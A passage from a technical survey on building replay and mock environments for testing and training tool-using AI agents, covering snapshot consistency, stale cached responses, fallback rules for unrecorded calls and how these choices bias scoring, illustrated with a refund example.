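Re-execution sets only the services' data, and the developer decides separately what the agent reads. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents continue from a shortened version of their history. It repeats the recorded calls in the shell session the agent will use, but keeps the calls and their outputs out of the agent's context. In the refund example, a developer could give the agent a summary that omits the $30 refund and see whether the agent checks the charge before issuing another refund.

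The remaining procedure is to load a transcript into the agent's context and a matching snapshot into the mock as its data. The developer can edit either one, or write both from scratch, to create situations that nobody recorded. However, the procedure does not ensure that the transcript and snapshot agree.

| Procedure | Realism | Cost | Risk of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed the data and give a fresh task | Realistic data, but no earlier actions by the agent | One set of data per situation | Low, because only the task and the data have to agree |
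| Re-execute a recorded prefix | A real history and the data it produced | Grows with the length of the prefix | Low if every response matches the recording |
| Load a transcript and a snapshot | Depends on how the developer made them | Fast to load, but slow to prepare by hand | High unless both come from the same run |

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares how long different methods take to return to an earlier point in software-repair tasks. Its own snapshot system averaged 1.86 milliseconds, and two existing ones took 425 and 644 milliseconds. Copying the files and repeating the agent's actions took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent on the actions and most of the rest on restarting the agent's program. A million starts would take about half an hour of machine time at the fastest speed and 164 days at the slowest. Repeating the actions would be much quicker in a small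 refund mock, where they only update a few database rows.

### What has to match

Everything that happened in the transcript must hold in the service's data. The transition rule *F* from the first section makes this precise. Suppose the transcript contains the calls *c*₁ to *c*ₜ and the responses *r*₁ to *r*ₜ, and the mock starts with the state *s*. The two are consistent if there is an earlier state *s*₀ for which

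(*r*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = *F*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ) for *i* = 1, …, *t*, and *s*ₜ = *s*.

Making the transcript's calls from *s*₀ would produce the transcript's responses and leave the service in the loaded state. The loaded data can include things the transcript doesn't mention, such as other customers' charges, but it cannot contradict the transcript.

Suppose the developer stops the refund example just after the $30 refund. The agent has read the charge, requested the refund, and received the refund's ID and the status "pending". It has not read the charge again or emailed the customer.

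| Part of the data | Value that fits the transcript | What a mismatch could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Refund re_B1 belongs to charge ch_A1 | The agent looks up its refund and gets "not found" |
| Balance | $30 refunded, $50 still refundable | The agent concludes that the refund failed and repeats it |
| Saved response | The idempotency key, with its request and response | A safe retry creates a second refund |
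| Permissions | The agent's key can issue refunds for this account | The service rejects an action it has just allowed |
| Clock | Seconds after the refund | The key has expired, or a new refund looks overdue |
| Pending events | The refund succeeds or fails at a set time | The refund stays pending forever |
| Sent email | No confirmation to this customer | The scoring program counts an email the agent didn't send |

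If the mock starts with the wrong balance, the scoring program can reward the mistake the developer wants to prevent. If the snapshot comes from before the $30 refund, the agent reads "$0 refunded" and may send the $30 again. The mock then shows only one $30 refund, which is the correct total, so the scoring program gives full marks. On the real service, the customer would have received $60.

The data must also match what the agent has already said. For example, if the agent has told the customer that a second order is unaffected, the data must contain a second order.

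Sometimes several states fit the same transcript. If the transcript ends with a timeout instead of "pending", the service may or may not have processed the refund. The developer can create both versions and give the agent the same transcript in each. Retrying with the original idempotency key is safe in both, but retrying with a new key pays the customer twice if the first refund was processed. An agent cannot do well on both versions by guessing which one it is in.

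Editing a transcript after the run can leave it out of step with the environment's state. Suppose the agent refunded the wrong customer, and the developer rewrites the transcript to show the correct refund. The wrong refund is still in the database. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) calls such a combination of transcript and state "off-support", which here means that no real run would produce it. The developer should instead go back to the point before the mistake and execute the corrected call.

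The states of the services also have to be consistent with one another. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of the changes. If the developer restores only the local files, the report no longer agrees with the database. For remote services without snapshots, the paper's system records how to undo each change, for example by saving a database row's original values. If a payment provider's test mode has no snapshots, the developer can instead create a new charge and re-execute the prefix.

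For a mock, the most reliable approach is to re-execute the prefix once, check it, and save the resulting transcript and snapshot together. Every episode can then load them quickly.

```
function build_start(prefix, starting_data):
    mock.load(starting_data)
    ids = empty map                   // recorded ID -> new ID
    transcript = empty list

    for each step in prefix:
        mock.advance_clock(step.time) // also delivers due events
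        call     = replace_ids(step.call, ids)
        response = mock.execute(call)
        ids.add(new IDs in response, matched to step.response)

        if response != replace_ids(step.response, ids):
            stop and report the step
        text = replace_ids(step.agent_text, ids)
        transcript.append(text, call, response)

    return transcript, mock.snapshot()
```

The ID map is necessary if the mock generates new IDs, because later calls and messages have to use the new IDs too. A mock that generates the same IDs in every run, such as Canale and Soulis's, doesn't need the map.

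### Stored responses don't recreate writes

Some replay systems use recorded responses for the calls in the prefix instead of executing them. In the system of Luan and colleagues, the agent program restarts from the original task and settings, and the replay intercepts each model or tool call. It compares the call's position and normalized content with the next record and, if both match, returns the stored response. At the first mismatch, it stops instead of searching for another record that fits. Once the program reaches the chosen point, its calls go to the live models and tools.

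In Luan and colleagues' tests on 536 failed runs, replaying a recorded prefix reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for rerunning the whole task. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused only two or three recorded events, as it did in 71% of cases, and about 26 points when it reused at least nine. Longer prefixes leave fewer earlier decisions to chance. A language model judged whether each failure was the same, and a manual audit suggested that about 3% to 7% of its judgments were wrong or uncertain.

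However, a stored response restores only what the agent saw. Luan and colleagues point out that returning a recorded success message for a write doesn't create the written object. If the replay returns a stored "Refund accepted" and then connects the agent to a mock, the mock's data still has $0 refunded. The method is safe if the agent never needs the result of an earlier write, or if the developer also restores the data from a snapshot. Luan and colleagues didn't exclude runs that depended on earlier writes, so some of their replays may have continued with the wrong data.

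*Chronicle* uses stored responses to start at the moment of a harmful call and test whether new code would stop it. In this method, called cut-point replay, the developer marks every point where the program calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and decides which points run live. The others return their recorded outputs. For example, a stored model response can supply the original bad refund request to a refund tool running new code, so the model doesn't have to make the same mistake again.

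The system was tested on a small set of six incidents: a refund based on the order number instead of the price, an invoice in the wrong currency, an oversized trade, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In the trade, the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when asked to sell about $1,000 worth. Each incident had an unsafe tool and a corrected version with a guard, such as a spending cap. Cut-point tests rejected all six unsafe tools and accepted all six corrected ones, as well as versions with harmless edits. Tests that replaced every call with its recorded output rejected every version, because these tests always returned the recorded unsafe result.

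To see whether the tests could find other faults, *Chronicle* made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing one comparison with another. Cut-point tests detected 51 of them. Tests that replaced every call detected none, because they never run the tool. Cut-point tests missed 141 changes, none of which let the recorded harmful action through. Of these, 110 had no effect that a test based on the same recording could detect, and the other 31 altered only details such as a status label.

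These results show that the method works on simple cases, but they don't show how well it would find faults elsewhere. The same people wrote the incidents, guards and tests. Each agent had only three steps, with no loops or retries, and a fixed program replaced the model. *Chronicle* checks how many times each marked call occurs but not the order of different calls, so it could miss an email sent before a refund instead of after it.

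To test the agent's decision rather than the tool's code, the developer would use stored responses for the earlier steps and run the model live. Every tool the agent can use from then on needs a mock whose data matches those responses.

### State that a snapshot can miss

Copying the database may not be enough to restore an episode's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots in an environment where simulated tools failed at random in 5% or 20% of calls. They restored 24 different states and continued each with a fixed program instead of a model. Each restored run used the same random seed as the original run.

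| How they recreated the state | States that diverged, 5% failures | States that diverged, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Re-executed the prefix | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored the snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored the snapshot and the random-number position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A random-number generator produces a fixed sequence for each seed, and the original run had already used part of it. The snapshot didn't store the generator's position, so the restored program started the sequence again from the beginning and its tools failed at different moments. Re-executing the prefix used up the same numbers as the original run, which left the generator at the correct position.

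Comparing restored copies with one another could not reveal the error, because all of them were wrong in the same way. Five copies of each snapshot agreed in all 24 states. Only a comparison with the original run or a re-executed prefix showed the difference. The final score was also the same in every case, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded.

For training, a different sequence of random failures may be just as useful. But to recreate a particular incident, such as a connection that drops right after a refund, the developer needs the failure to happen at the same moment.

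Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found a restore that had no effect. In AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated phone, email, music and payment apps, they copied a saved database file back into place, but the program kept using a database it had already loaded into memory, and no error appeared. A developer can detect this by restoring a snapshot that contains a known unusual value, such as a $17 refund, and checking for that value through the mock's normal interface.

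### How faithfully AppWorld runs replay

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) examines re-execution in more detail in AppWorld, where the agent acts by writing Python code that calls the apps. Liu and Lu replayed all 71 failures from an archive of 147 runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each replay began with fresh apps and executed the recorded code unchanged, without a model.

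Each run was replayed twice under each of two conditions, for 284 attempts in total. The first condition used the archive's declared settings, including its random seed. The second also reset the random-number generator to that seed before every interaction.

To pass the strict check, both replays had to print the same text as the original, apart from minor differences in spacing. They also had to produce identical files of database changes, the same verdict from AppWorld's scoring program, and the same numbers of passed and failed tests.

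| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap of 26 runs came mostly from logins. When an agent logs in, AppWorld issues a token, a string that later calls include to prove who is making them. The token's expiry time is partly random, so the token's text can change between replays. Of the 29 runs that failed the strict check under the declared settings, 25 first differed in this text. All 41 runs with at most one login request passed under both settings. Of the 30 runs with more than one, only one passed under the declared settings, and 27 passed when the generator was reset.

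The changed text usually had no effect on the data. Liu and Lu let the 25 runs continue, and 24 ended with the correct database changes and verdict. The other did not finish within the time limit, so no count in the table reaches 71. Without the text comparison, the gap between the settings fell from 26 runs to four.

The database differences in those four runs were real, and included text messages and password-reset codes in the phone app. Comparing only the verdict hid them, and is also a weak check here because every original run had failed, so a replay only had to fail with the same test counts.

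The right check depends on what runs next. Differences in token text may not matter if the developer only needs the final data from a fixed program, but a live agent reads that text and might respond to it.

A developer should also take the database snapshot before running any scoring code. If Liu and Lu had exported the database changes after scoring instead of before, only 35 and 58 runs would have passed the strict check. The scoring program changed which database the export function read, so the export could contain data from the wrong one.

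### The login token that changed a later write

One run passed the strict check under both settings but left the apps in different states. The agent had logged in 20 times and printed only the first token, which was the same under both settings, so the printed text matched. With the resets, all 20 logins produced the same token, as in the original run, but under the declared settings each login produced a different one.

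Liu and Lu then added a short program to the end of both replays. It logged out with the latest token and used the first token to read some data and add a playlist.

- **With resets**, the latest token was identical to the first, so logging out canceled both. The app rejected the read and the write.
- **Under the declared settings**, the latest token was different, so the first remained valid. The app accepted both calls and created the playlist.

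AppWorld keeps its list of canceled tokens in memory, so the saved database changes didn't include it. To confirm the cause, Liu and Lu made the first and latest tokens identical in both replays, and the app rejected the calls in both. When they made the tokens different, the app accepted the calls in both, although only one of two attempts at this comparison finished.

If the write had been a refund, one restored episode would have paid the customer and the other would have returned an error, even though the agent's transcript and the database looked the same in both episodes beforehand. A snapshot therefore has to include login sessions and canceled tokens, even if the service keeps them outside its main database. A useful test of a restored state is to make the kinds of calls the agent might make next and compare the results with those from a re-executed prefix.

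In the same run, a request for a password-reset code returned the same response in both replays, but the apps stored different codes because the random-number generators were at different positions. This difference was less serious because either code would have worked, and setting the generators to the same position removed it.

This is one run with a program that Liu and Lu wrote to expose the problem, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. The study also used only one model's runs and an old version of AppWorld. Liu and Lu found no differences in a smaller test of 12 runs from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

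### Working out the state from a recording

Many recordings contain no snapshot, so the developer has to infer the starting data from the calls and responses. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* to check their simulated version of Lark, a workplace app. They took 50 recorded interactions with the real app, half of them failures, and worked out what data must have existed before each one. They then loaded that data into the simulator and repeated the calls. Without this data, the simulator might have returned an error only because a user or calendar was missing.

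In 47 of 50 cases, the simulator with the reconstructed data matched the real app on whether a call succeeded. A simulator based only on the documentation matched it in 29. The test was small and used one app, and it doesn't show whether the reconstruction would support a long episode.

A recording shows only part of the service's state. If a read returns "$80 charge, $30 refunded", we know the charge and the refund total, but not whether there was one $30 refund or two of $15, whether the money has arrived, or whether the customer has other charges. Later steps can fill some gaps. For example, if a later $50 refund succeeds, no dispute was blocking it.

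Recordings can also seem to conflict. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) rebuilt 50 phone apps from 1,570 recordings of people using them. One recording might show a home page for Xi'an and another a home page for Beijing. The system treats these as the same page with different starting values for the city. If the same action has different effects and nothing in the recordings explains why, the system leaves the action out.

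On 200 recorded tasks from ten of the apps, the rebuilt versions correctly reproduced 91.1%, including the intermediate effects, compared with 59.8% for the best alternative method. The result fell to 79.1% when the system checked the rebuilt apps with its own tests instead of the original recordings. Agents trained in those versions kept 54.7% of their improvement on real phones, compared with 94.0% for agents trained in the versions checked against the recordings.

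Leaving out uncertain behavior is reasonable for ordinary tasks, but it could remove the action that makes a state dangerous. If a refund's status is uncertain, the developer can instead create a separate starting state for each plausible status, such as pending or completed.

### Trying out a start

A consistent start can still be a poor test if the outcome is mostly luck. To screen for this, Canale and Soulis made five attempts per run, each time repeating the agent's original action at the first irreversible step and then letting the agent continue. They kept failed runs only if the agent recovered in at most one of the five attempts, and successful runs only if it succeeded in at least four. This left 103 of the 143 candidate runs.

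They used the same comparison to measure the effect of replacing an action. Their score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the original action, both from the same starting point. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts after a corrected refund and in one of five after the original, the correction scores 60 percentage points, not 80. The subtraction is needed because some agents recover from the original action without help.

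The prefix should also suit the agent that continues from it. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) re-executed prefixes of software-repair runs in fresh containers and gave the recorded messages to either the same model or a different one. In 707 of 708 cases, all the repeated commands gave the same return codes as before. When a different model took over about 30% of the way through, its first action differed from the recorded one in about three quarters of cases. With the same model, this happened in 6% to 35% of cases, depending on the model.

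An agent that starts from another model's prefix may face a situation it would not have created. For example, an agent that always confirms the customer's identity before a refund could start in an episode where the earlier model skipped that check. This tests whether the agent notices the omission, but a failure doesn't show how often it would reach that state by itself. To estimate that, the developer needs prefixes from the agent's own runs, and has to collect new ones as training changes its behavior.

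## What breaks when the agent leaves the recorded path

A recording holds the calls that one agent made in one run, and even the same agent rarely repeats them exactly. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4 worked through 50 synthetic data problems three times each. It made the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. A replay environment therefore often has to answer calls that the recording lacks or contains in a different order.

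### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Refund example | Does the lookup reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing response | The agent asks for a list of past refunds, which the recorded agent never did | Yes |
| Stale read after a write | The agent refunds $30, and the charge still shows $0 refunded | No |
| Response from the wrong moment | The charge shows $30 refunded before the agent has refunded anything | No |
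| Unknown identifier | The agent gets an invented ID for a new refund, then finds no refund under that ID | Only at the later call |
| Disagreement between services | The agent refunds $20, but the recorded inbox contains a receipt for $30 | No |

A missing response is the easiest failure to handle, because the replay program can detect that it found nothing. The other failures are harder to notice. A stale read, for example, returns a correctly formatted response that the real service once sent, but in a different situation. No error appears in the log, and the scoring program counts any resulting mistake as the agent's.

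Stale reads also affect coding agents. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that reads a file, changes it and reads it again. A cache that matches calls only by tool name and arguments returns the old text on the second read, so the agent may conclude that its change failed.

Unknown identifiers first appear when the agent makes a write that isn't in the recording. Suppose the agent requests an unrecorded $20 refund, and the environment generates a success message with the refund ID re_C7. The recording doesn't contain re_C7, so every later call about that refund will fail to match a recorded one.

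A developer can find some of the silent failures afterwards with a short program that checks the refund totals in every transcript. If nobody else can refund the charge, the refund total in each read should equal the starting total plus the refunds accepted so far in the episode, minus any that failed.

### A second refund and a missing refund

Suppose the replay looks up each response by the request text alone and returns the first match. The agent refunds $30 and then checks the charge.

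| Step | Agent's call | Replay | Real service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the charge | $0 refunded | $0 refunded |
| 2 | Refund $30 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 3 | Read the charge | $0 refunded | $30 refunded |
| 4 | Refund $30 with a new idempotency key | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5 | Read the charge | $0 refunded | $60 refunded |

The response at step 3 can lead the agent to issue the second refund, just as a mock with a fixed total can. The real service would refuse a third $30 refund because only $20 of the $80 charge remains, but the replay accepts any number of refunds.

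The developer cannot fix this by changing the scoring. Penalizing the second refund punishes the agent for believing what it read, but not penalizing it lets the agent practice refunding customers twice.

Matching by occurrence number fixes that case, but it returns "$30 refunded" too early if the agent reads the charge twice before acting. The agent may then tell the customer that the money is on its way and stop without issuing the refund.

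*Chronicle* checks call counts, which would show that the agent never requested the refund. But if the agent reads the charge twice and then issues the refund anyway, without reading the charge again, it makes two reads and one refund, as in the recording. The check then passes even though the second read returned a false total. *Chronicle* suggests also comparing the order of the calls.

A key that includes the preceding writes avoids both errors but causes more misses, because any write that the recorded agent didn't make leaves the later reads without a match.

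### How small gaps compound

If each call matches the recording with probability *p*, independently of the others, an episode of *n* calls stays on the recorded path with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, that probability is about 0.36.

| Chance that a call matches | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
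| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

To keep 90% of 20-call episodes on the path, the developer would need a match rate of about 99.5% per call.

Real misses are not independent, so the share of episodes that stay on the recorded path can be higher or lower than independence would predict. Suppose an agent always lists past refunds first, and the recording lacks that call. In 20-call episodes, 95% of calls match, but every episode leaves the path. If the same number of misses all fall in 5% of episodes, the other 95% stay on the path. Developers should therefore count the episodes without a miss, because the match rate per call is a poor guide to that number.

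In the software-repair tests described earlier, Gonuguntla also measured how long agents stay on a recorded path. The models ran with their randomness setting at zero. The table shows how much of the remaining recording the agents repeated, on average, before their first different command, for runs that started about 30% of the way through.

| Model that made the recording | Same model continues | Other model continues |
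|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 74% | 8% |

The comparison counted two commands as different if their text differed, even when they did the same thing. Still, the gap between the two models was large when each continued its own runs. Gonuguntla attributes the gap to how the models were served. The smaller model used a compressed number format whose results varied with how the server grouped requests, so setting randomness to zero didn't make its output repeatable.

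### Firefly's two-stage lookup

*Firefly* has the most detailed published figures on what happens to calls that a recording doesn't contain. Its developers collected about 3,000 tool servers from a public registry, of which roughly 900 offered at least one tool. A language model then checked each server against four conditions:

- The server keeps no memory between calls.
- It needs no login or user-owned key.
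- It describes its inputs clearly.
- It does something more useful than echoing its input.

Only 240 servers, with 993 tools, met all four. A payment account would fail the first two, so the results below come from the type of service that is easiest to replay.

A strong language model explored these servers and saved every call with its response. The developers then worked backwards from the saved results to write tasks. In one task, the agent must find out whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and how many years apart. The known solution is to look up each domain's registration record.

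During training and evaluation, a simulator replaces the live servers. It handles each call in two stages. First, a simple program searches the saved calls. If the new call is identical to a saved one, the program returns the saved response. If nothing similar exists, it returns an error. In all other cases, it passes the most similar saved calls to a language model, which chooses one of three outcomes:

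1. If the new call means the same as a saved one, for example because only a plural differs, the model returns the saved response unchanged.
2. If a minor detail differs, such as a request for a different file format, it writes a new response based on the saved ones.
3. If the meaning differs, it returns an error.

The search ranks calls from the task's known solution first, which reduces the risk of returning a response recorded at the wrong time. A weather tool, for instance, may have saved responses to the same question from several different days, and the task's correct answer depends on one of them.

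*Firefly* reports what happened to 124,765 calls from 16 evaluations, one of the untrained agent and 15 of versions saved during training.

| Outcome | Share of calls | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to a saved call | 33.1% | Saved response |
| Judged equivalent to a saved call | 18.4% | Saved response |
| Minor difference | 13.8% | Generated response |
| Rejected by the language model | 34.7% | Error |
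| Rejected by the search program | 0.0% | Error |

According to the paper, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real output, but this figure excludes errors. The simulator delivered a response to 65.3% of calls (33.1% + 18.4% + 13.8%), and exact copies made up 51.5% of all calls (51.5 / 65.3 = 78.9%). Because the agent also receives errors, 51.5% better describes what the agent receives.

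The 51.5% includes the 18.4% of calls that the model judged equivalent to a saved call. For these, the agent receives a real response to the saved call rather than to its own, so whether the response is right for the agent's call depends on the model's judgment.

The search program rejected no calls, but this means only that every call resembled some saved call closely enough to reach the language model. The model then rejected more than half of the calls it received.

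### Are the rejected calls really wrong?

*Firefly*'s main argument for returning errors is that every task comes from a known solution, and the simulator has all the responses that this solution needs. An agent can therefore always succeed without making an unfamiliar call. It can also retry after an error, as it would with a real service.

*Firefly* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare every call with the saved ones and classify it as an exact match, a minor deviation or a major deviation. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls were exact matches, 10.4% were minor deviations and 13.8% were major ones. In failed runs, 66.8% were major deviations. The paper concludes that the errors mostly affect calls that are wrong, such as those about the wrong entity, and seldom affect valid alternatives.

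The data cannot support that conclusion, because a rejection can cause the failure. Suppose an agent tries to find the two registration dates with an encyclopedia tool. If nobody saved that lookup, the agent gets an error and may run out of attempts. Its run then counts as a failure with major deviations, even though the live tool might have given the right answer. The same pattern could appear even if every rejected call were a valid alternative. Retries strengthen the pattern, since an agent that tries four versions of a rejected call adds four deviations to a failed run.

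The paper also notes that the untrained agent shows the same relationship, but that agent used the same simulator, so its failures are ambiguous in the same way. In successful runs, 13.8% of calls were major deviations, but the paper doesn't report how the simulator answered them. Some may have returned errors from which the agent recovered, and those calls would not be evidence that alternative paths can succeed.

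A direct test would take fairly little effort. The tools only read information, so the developers could send a sample of rejected calls to the live servers and have people judge whether the responses would have helped.

The scores depend somewhat on which models make these judgments. In the main evaluation, one small model both ran the simulator and graded the final answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both jobs instead, the agents' scores rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Because the model changed for both jobs at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from fewer rejections and how much from more generous grading.

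Rejecting unfamiliar calls is still a sensible choice for *Firefly*'s tasks. A wrongly rejected lookup slows the agent down, while a false response could lead it to a wrong answer. *Firefly* does acknowledge that the errors "may narrow the policy toward explored paths". The case for rejecting calls is much weaker for refunds and deletions, where a known solution shows that the agent can finish the task but not that it can make the checks a careful person would make along the way.

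### One stored answer per call

In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a cache to keep simulated tool responses consistent during training. They had language models invent 15,096 tasks and the tools for each, and another model write the tools' responses. Their training method runs each task 16 times and compares the rewards. If the same call in the same situation got different responses, some runs would score higher by luck, and the agent would learn from those misleading rewards.

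To prevent this, they keep a list of calls and responses for each task:

*M* = {(*u*₁, *y*₁), (*u*₂, *y*₂), …}

Each *u* consists of a tool's name and its arguments, and *y* is the response. When the agent makes a call, the simulator looks for an entry whose call has the same meaning and returns its response. If there is none, the simulator writes a response and adds the new pair to the list. All runs of a task share one list. With 16 runs of ten calls each, a list can have at most 160 entries, and after training the average length was about 30. The whole list therefore fits in the simulator's prompt.

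In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) criticize SynthAgent, the system Lyu and colleagues describe in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*. Its cache returns the same response to identical reads even if the agent has changed something in between.

The criticism applies to this design because an entry doesn't record earlier writes. In one example task, the agent must fix a checkout service that is returning errors after a faulty update. If the agent checks the service, undoes the update and checks again with the same call, the list returns the original response, so the service still appears broken.

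Sharing the list can also cause the reverse problem. Suppose the first run to read a charge does so after issuing a $30 refund. The simulator stores "$30 refunded" and returns it to the other 15 runs before they have refunded anything. The order in which the runs read the charge therefore determines which error they all get.

How much this matters is less clear. Lee and colleagues trained seven models on SynthAgent's data, and six of them scored lower on AppWorld's standard test than before training. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the cache, because they trained the models to imitate stored runs, while Lyu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and the two sets of tasks also differ. In a better-controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues ran their own system with and without access to the earlier calls. The version without access produced worse agents in all 28 comparisons,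 although it wrote a new response each time instead of storing one.

Lyu and colleagues could keep the stability they wanted by adding the preceding writes to each entry. Two runs that had made the same changes would still get identical responses, but a run that had issued a refund would get a different response from one that hadn't. The list would be longer, and the simulator would have to generate more responses.

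### Choosing a fallback rule

The table compares five fallback rules on one example. Before issuing a refund, a careful agent asks for a list of past refunds on the charge, and the recording doesn't contain that call.

| Fallback rule | What the agent gets | Main risk | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing, because the episode ends | Losing the episodes in which the agent does something new | Reproducing a recorded failure |
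| Return an error | "Service unavailable" | Penalizing valid calls | Lookups with a known solution |
| Nearest match | Perhaps another charge's refunds | False facts in the right format | Variations in spelling |
| Generate | A plausible list | Contradicting earlier responses | Low-stakes reads |
| Hand over to a stateful mock | A list that includes the agent's own refunds | Mistakes in the mock's rules | Calls that change data, and reads that depend on them |

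**Stopping** is the most faithful rule for a single replay. Luan and colleagues use it for the recorded part of a run, since a mismatch there means the program is no longer reproducing the original. Stopping biases an evaluation if the developer drops the stopped episodes. Suppose 30 of 100 agents check for past refunds and never pay twice, while the other 70 skip the check and seven of them pay twice. The true rate of double payments is 7%. If every check is a miss, the 30 episodes with checks stop, and the measured rate is seven in 70, or 10%. If the second payments are the misses instead, those seven episodes stop, and the measured rate is zero. The developer should report how many episodes stopped and which calls stopped them.

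When the environment returns an **error** for a call that isn't in the recording, the message can mislead the agent or reveal the test. "Charge not found" is a false statement about the data, and the agent may act on it. "This call is not in the recording" tells the agent that it is in a test. A temporary outage is usually the best choice, because real services have outages and the agent can't infer anything about the charge from one. If the missed call is a write, the agent should also be able to find out that nothing changed. Otherwise, as after a dropped connection, it can't tell whether the write went through, and the recording may not contain a read that would show this.

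**Nearest match** works best when the arguments are search terms. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on tasks created from recorded runs. If an agent's arguments are close enough to those of a recorded call (a threshold of 0.75), the replay returns the recorded response. Otherwise it returns an error, so an agent that takes an entirely new route fails the task even if the route is valid.

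A similarity threshold is dangerous for payments. The method of Kamiński and colleagues compares individual fields and falls back on the text similarity measure in Python's difflib library. The pair "30" and "300" scores 0.8 on that measure, as does the pair "ch_A1" and "ch_A2". A rule that relied on it alone, with the same threshold, would answer a $300 refund request with the response to a $30 one and would confuse two customers' charges. Matching rules should always require amounts and identifiers to be identical.

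If a model generates the missing response, the agent can continue after any call, but the model has to keep track of everything the agent has changed.

Some systems instead run the real tool. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to detect misleading combinations of images and text, does this whenever its cache lacks a response. The paper justifies its cache on the grounds that every tool is stateless and its output depends only on the tool and the image and text under examination. Running such a tool again is harmless, but a refund tool isn't stateless, and running it would move money.

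Even harmless live reads can return data that has changed since the recording. Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% returned the recorded result, and nearly all the others succeeded but returned a different one. The share of unchanged results ranged from 90% for developer tools to 19% for science and health sources. An environment that fills gaps in a recording with live responses may therefore combine facts from different dates.

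### Handing over to a stateful mock

As with a replayed prefix, a handover works only if the mock's data already reflects what the agent has done. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in its run, shows one way to do this for files. It records the agent's working folder before and after each call. To resume from a chosen point, it returns the stored responses for the earlier calls, restores the files from that point and lets the agent continue with a live model.

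A payment service keeps its data outside that folder, so the developer can instead run the mock alongside the recording from the first call.

```
on_path = true

function answer(call):
    mock_response = mock.execute(call)

    if on_path and call matches next_record.call:
        response = next_record.response
        if mock_response differs from response:
            report_mismatch(call)
        move to the next record
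        return response

    on_path = false
    return mock_response
```

While the agent follows the recorded path, it receives the recorded responses, and the mock carries out the same writes in the background. At the first request that doesn't match the recording, the mock takes over with the correct refund total. The environment never returns to the recording after that, because later recorded responses may depend on a write that this agent didn't make. The mock must also store each refund under its recorded ID so the agent can still look it up after the handover.

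This arrangement also tests the mock, since every matched call compares it with the real service. If the two agree throughout the recording, the developer can use the mock from the beginning and avoid the handover and its complications. Recorded responses are then mainly useful for content that a mock cannot easily reproduce, such as documents and web pages.

### What the recorded agent never tried

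Recordings contain the least data on consequential actions, and what they omit also depends on the recorded agent's choices. The log of a single run may therefore be missing either the harmful action or the cautious one, and a developer needs both to compare them.

Suppose an agent requests a $30 refund and the connection drops, but the refund goes through. The developer has two logs of runs that continue from this point. In one, the agent sent the request again with a new idempotency key and paid the customer twice. In the other, the agent looked up the charge, saw the refund and stopped.

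| Next action | Using the log of the harmful run | Using the log of the safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 with a new key | "Refund accepted" | Miss |
| Read the charge | Miss | "$30 refunded" |
| Retry with the original key | Miss | Miss |
| Ask an employee | Miss | Miss |

If the fallback rule returns an error and the environment replays the log of the harmful run, the second refund succeeds at once, but every careful alternative fails. A scoring program that rewards finishing the task would then reward the double payment. A penalty for paying twice would remove that reward, but a careful agent still couldn't finish the task, so it would have no successful run to learn from.

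Replaying the safe run hides the harm instead. The second refund returns an error, as if the payment service had prevented it, but the real service would have issued it and the customer would have $60. A scoring program that checks for damage finds none, and the only consequence for the agent is a failed call.

In one data problem from *Replayable Financial Agents*, a trade record had a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but only the first run included a call to a tool that passes the problem to a person. If a developer had kept only one of the other two runs as the recording, a later agent that took the cautious step of asking for human help would have caused a miss.

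Scoring the call an agent attempts, regardless of the response, solves part of the problem. Kamiński and colleagues give some tasks a list of forbidden actions, and an agent that takes one fails the task. Agents used a forbidden destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs in which one was available, or 0.9%. This measures how often agents attempt a harmful action, but if the recorded run doesn't include that action, a replay cannot show what they would do next. For example, it cannot test whether an agent that deletes the wrong file notices the mistake and restores it.

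Statistical methods can sometimes correct for the choices of the recorded agent, if there are many recordings. Gonuguntla discusses the standard approach, which gives each recorded run a weight:

*w* = ∏ᵢ π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) / μ(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

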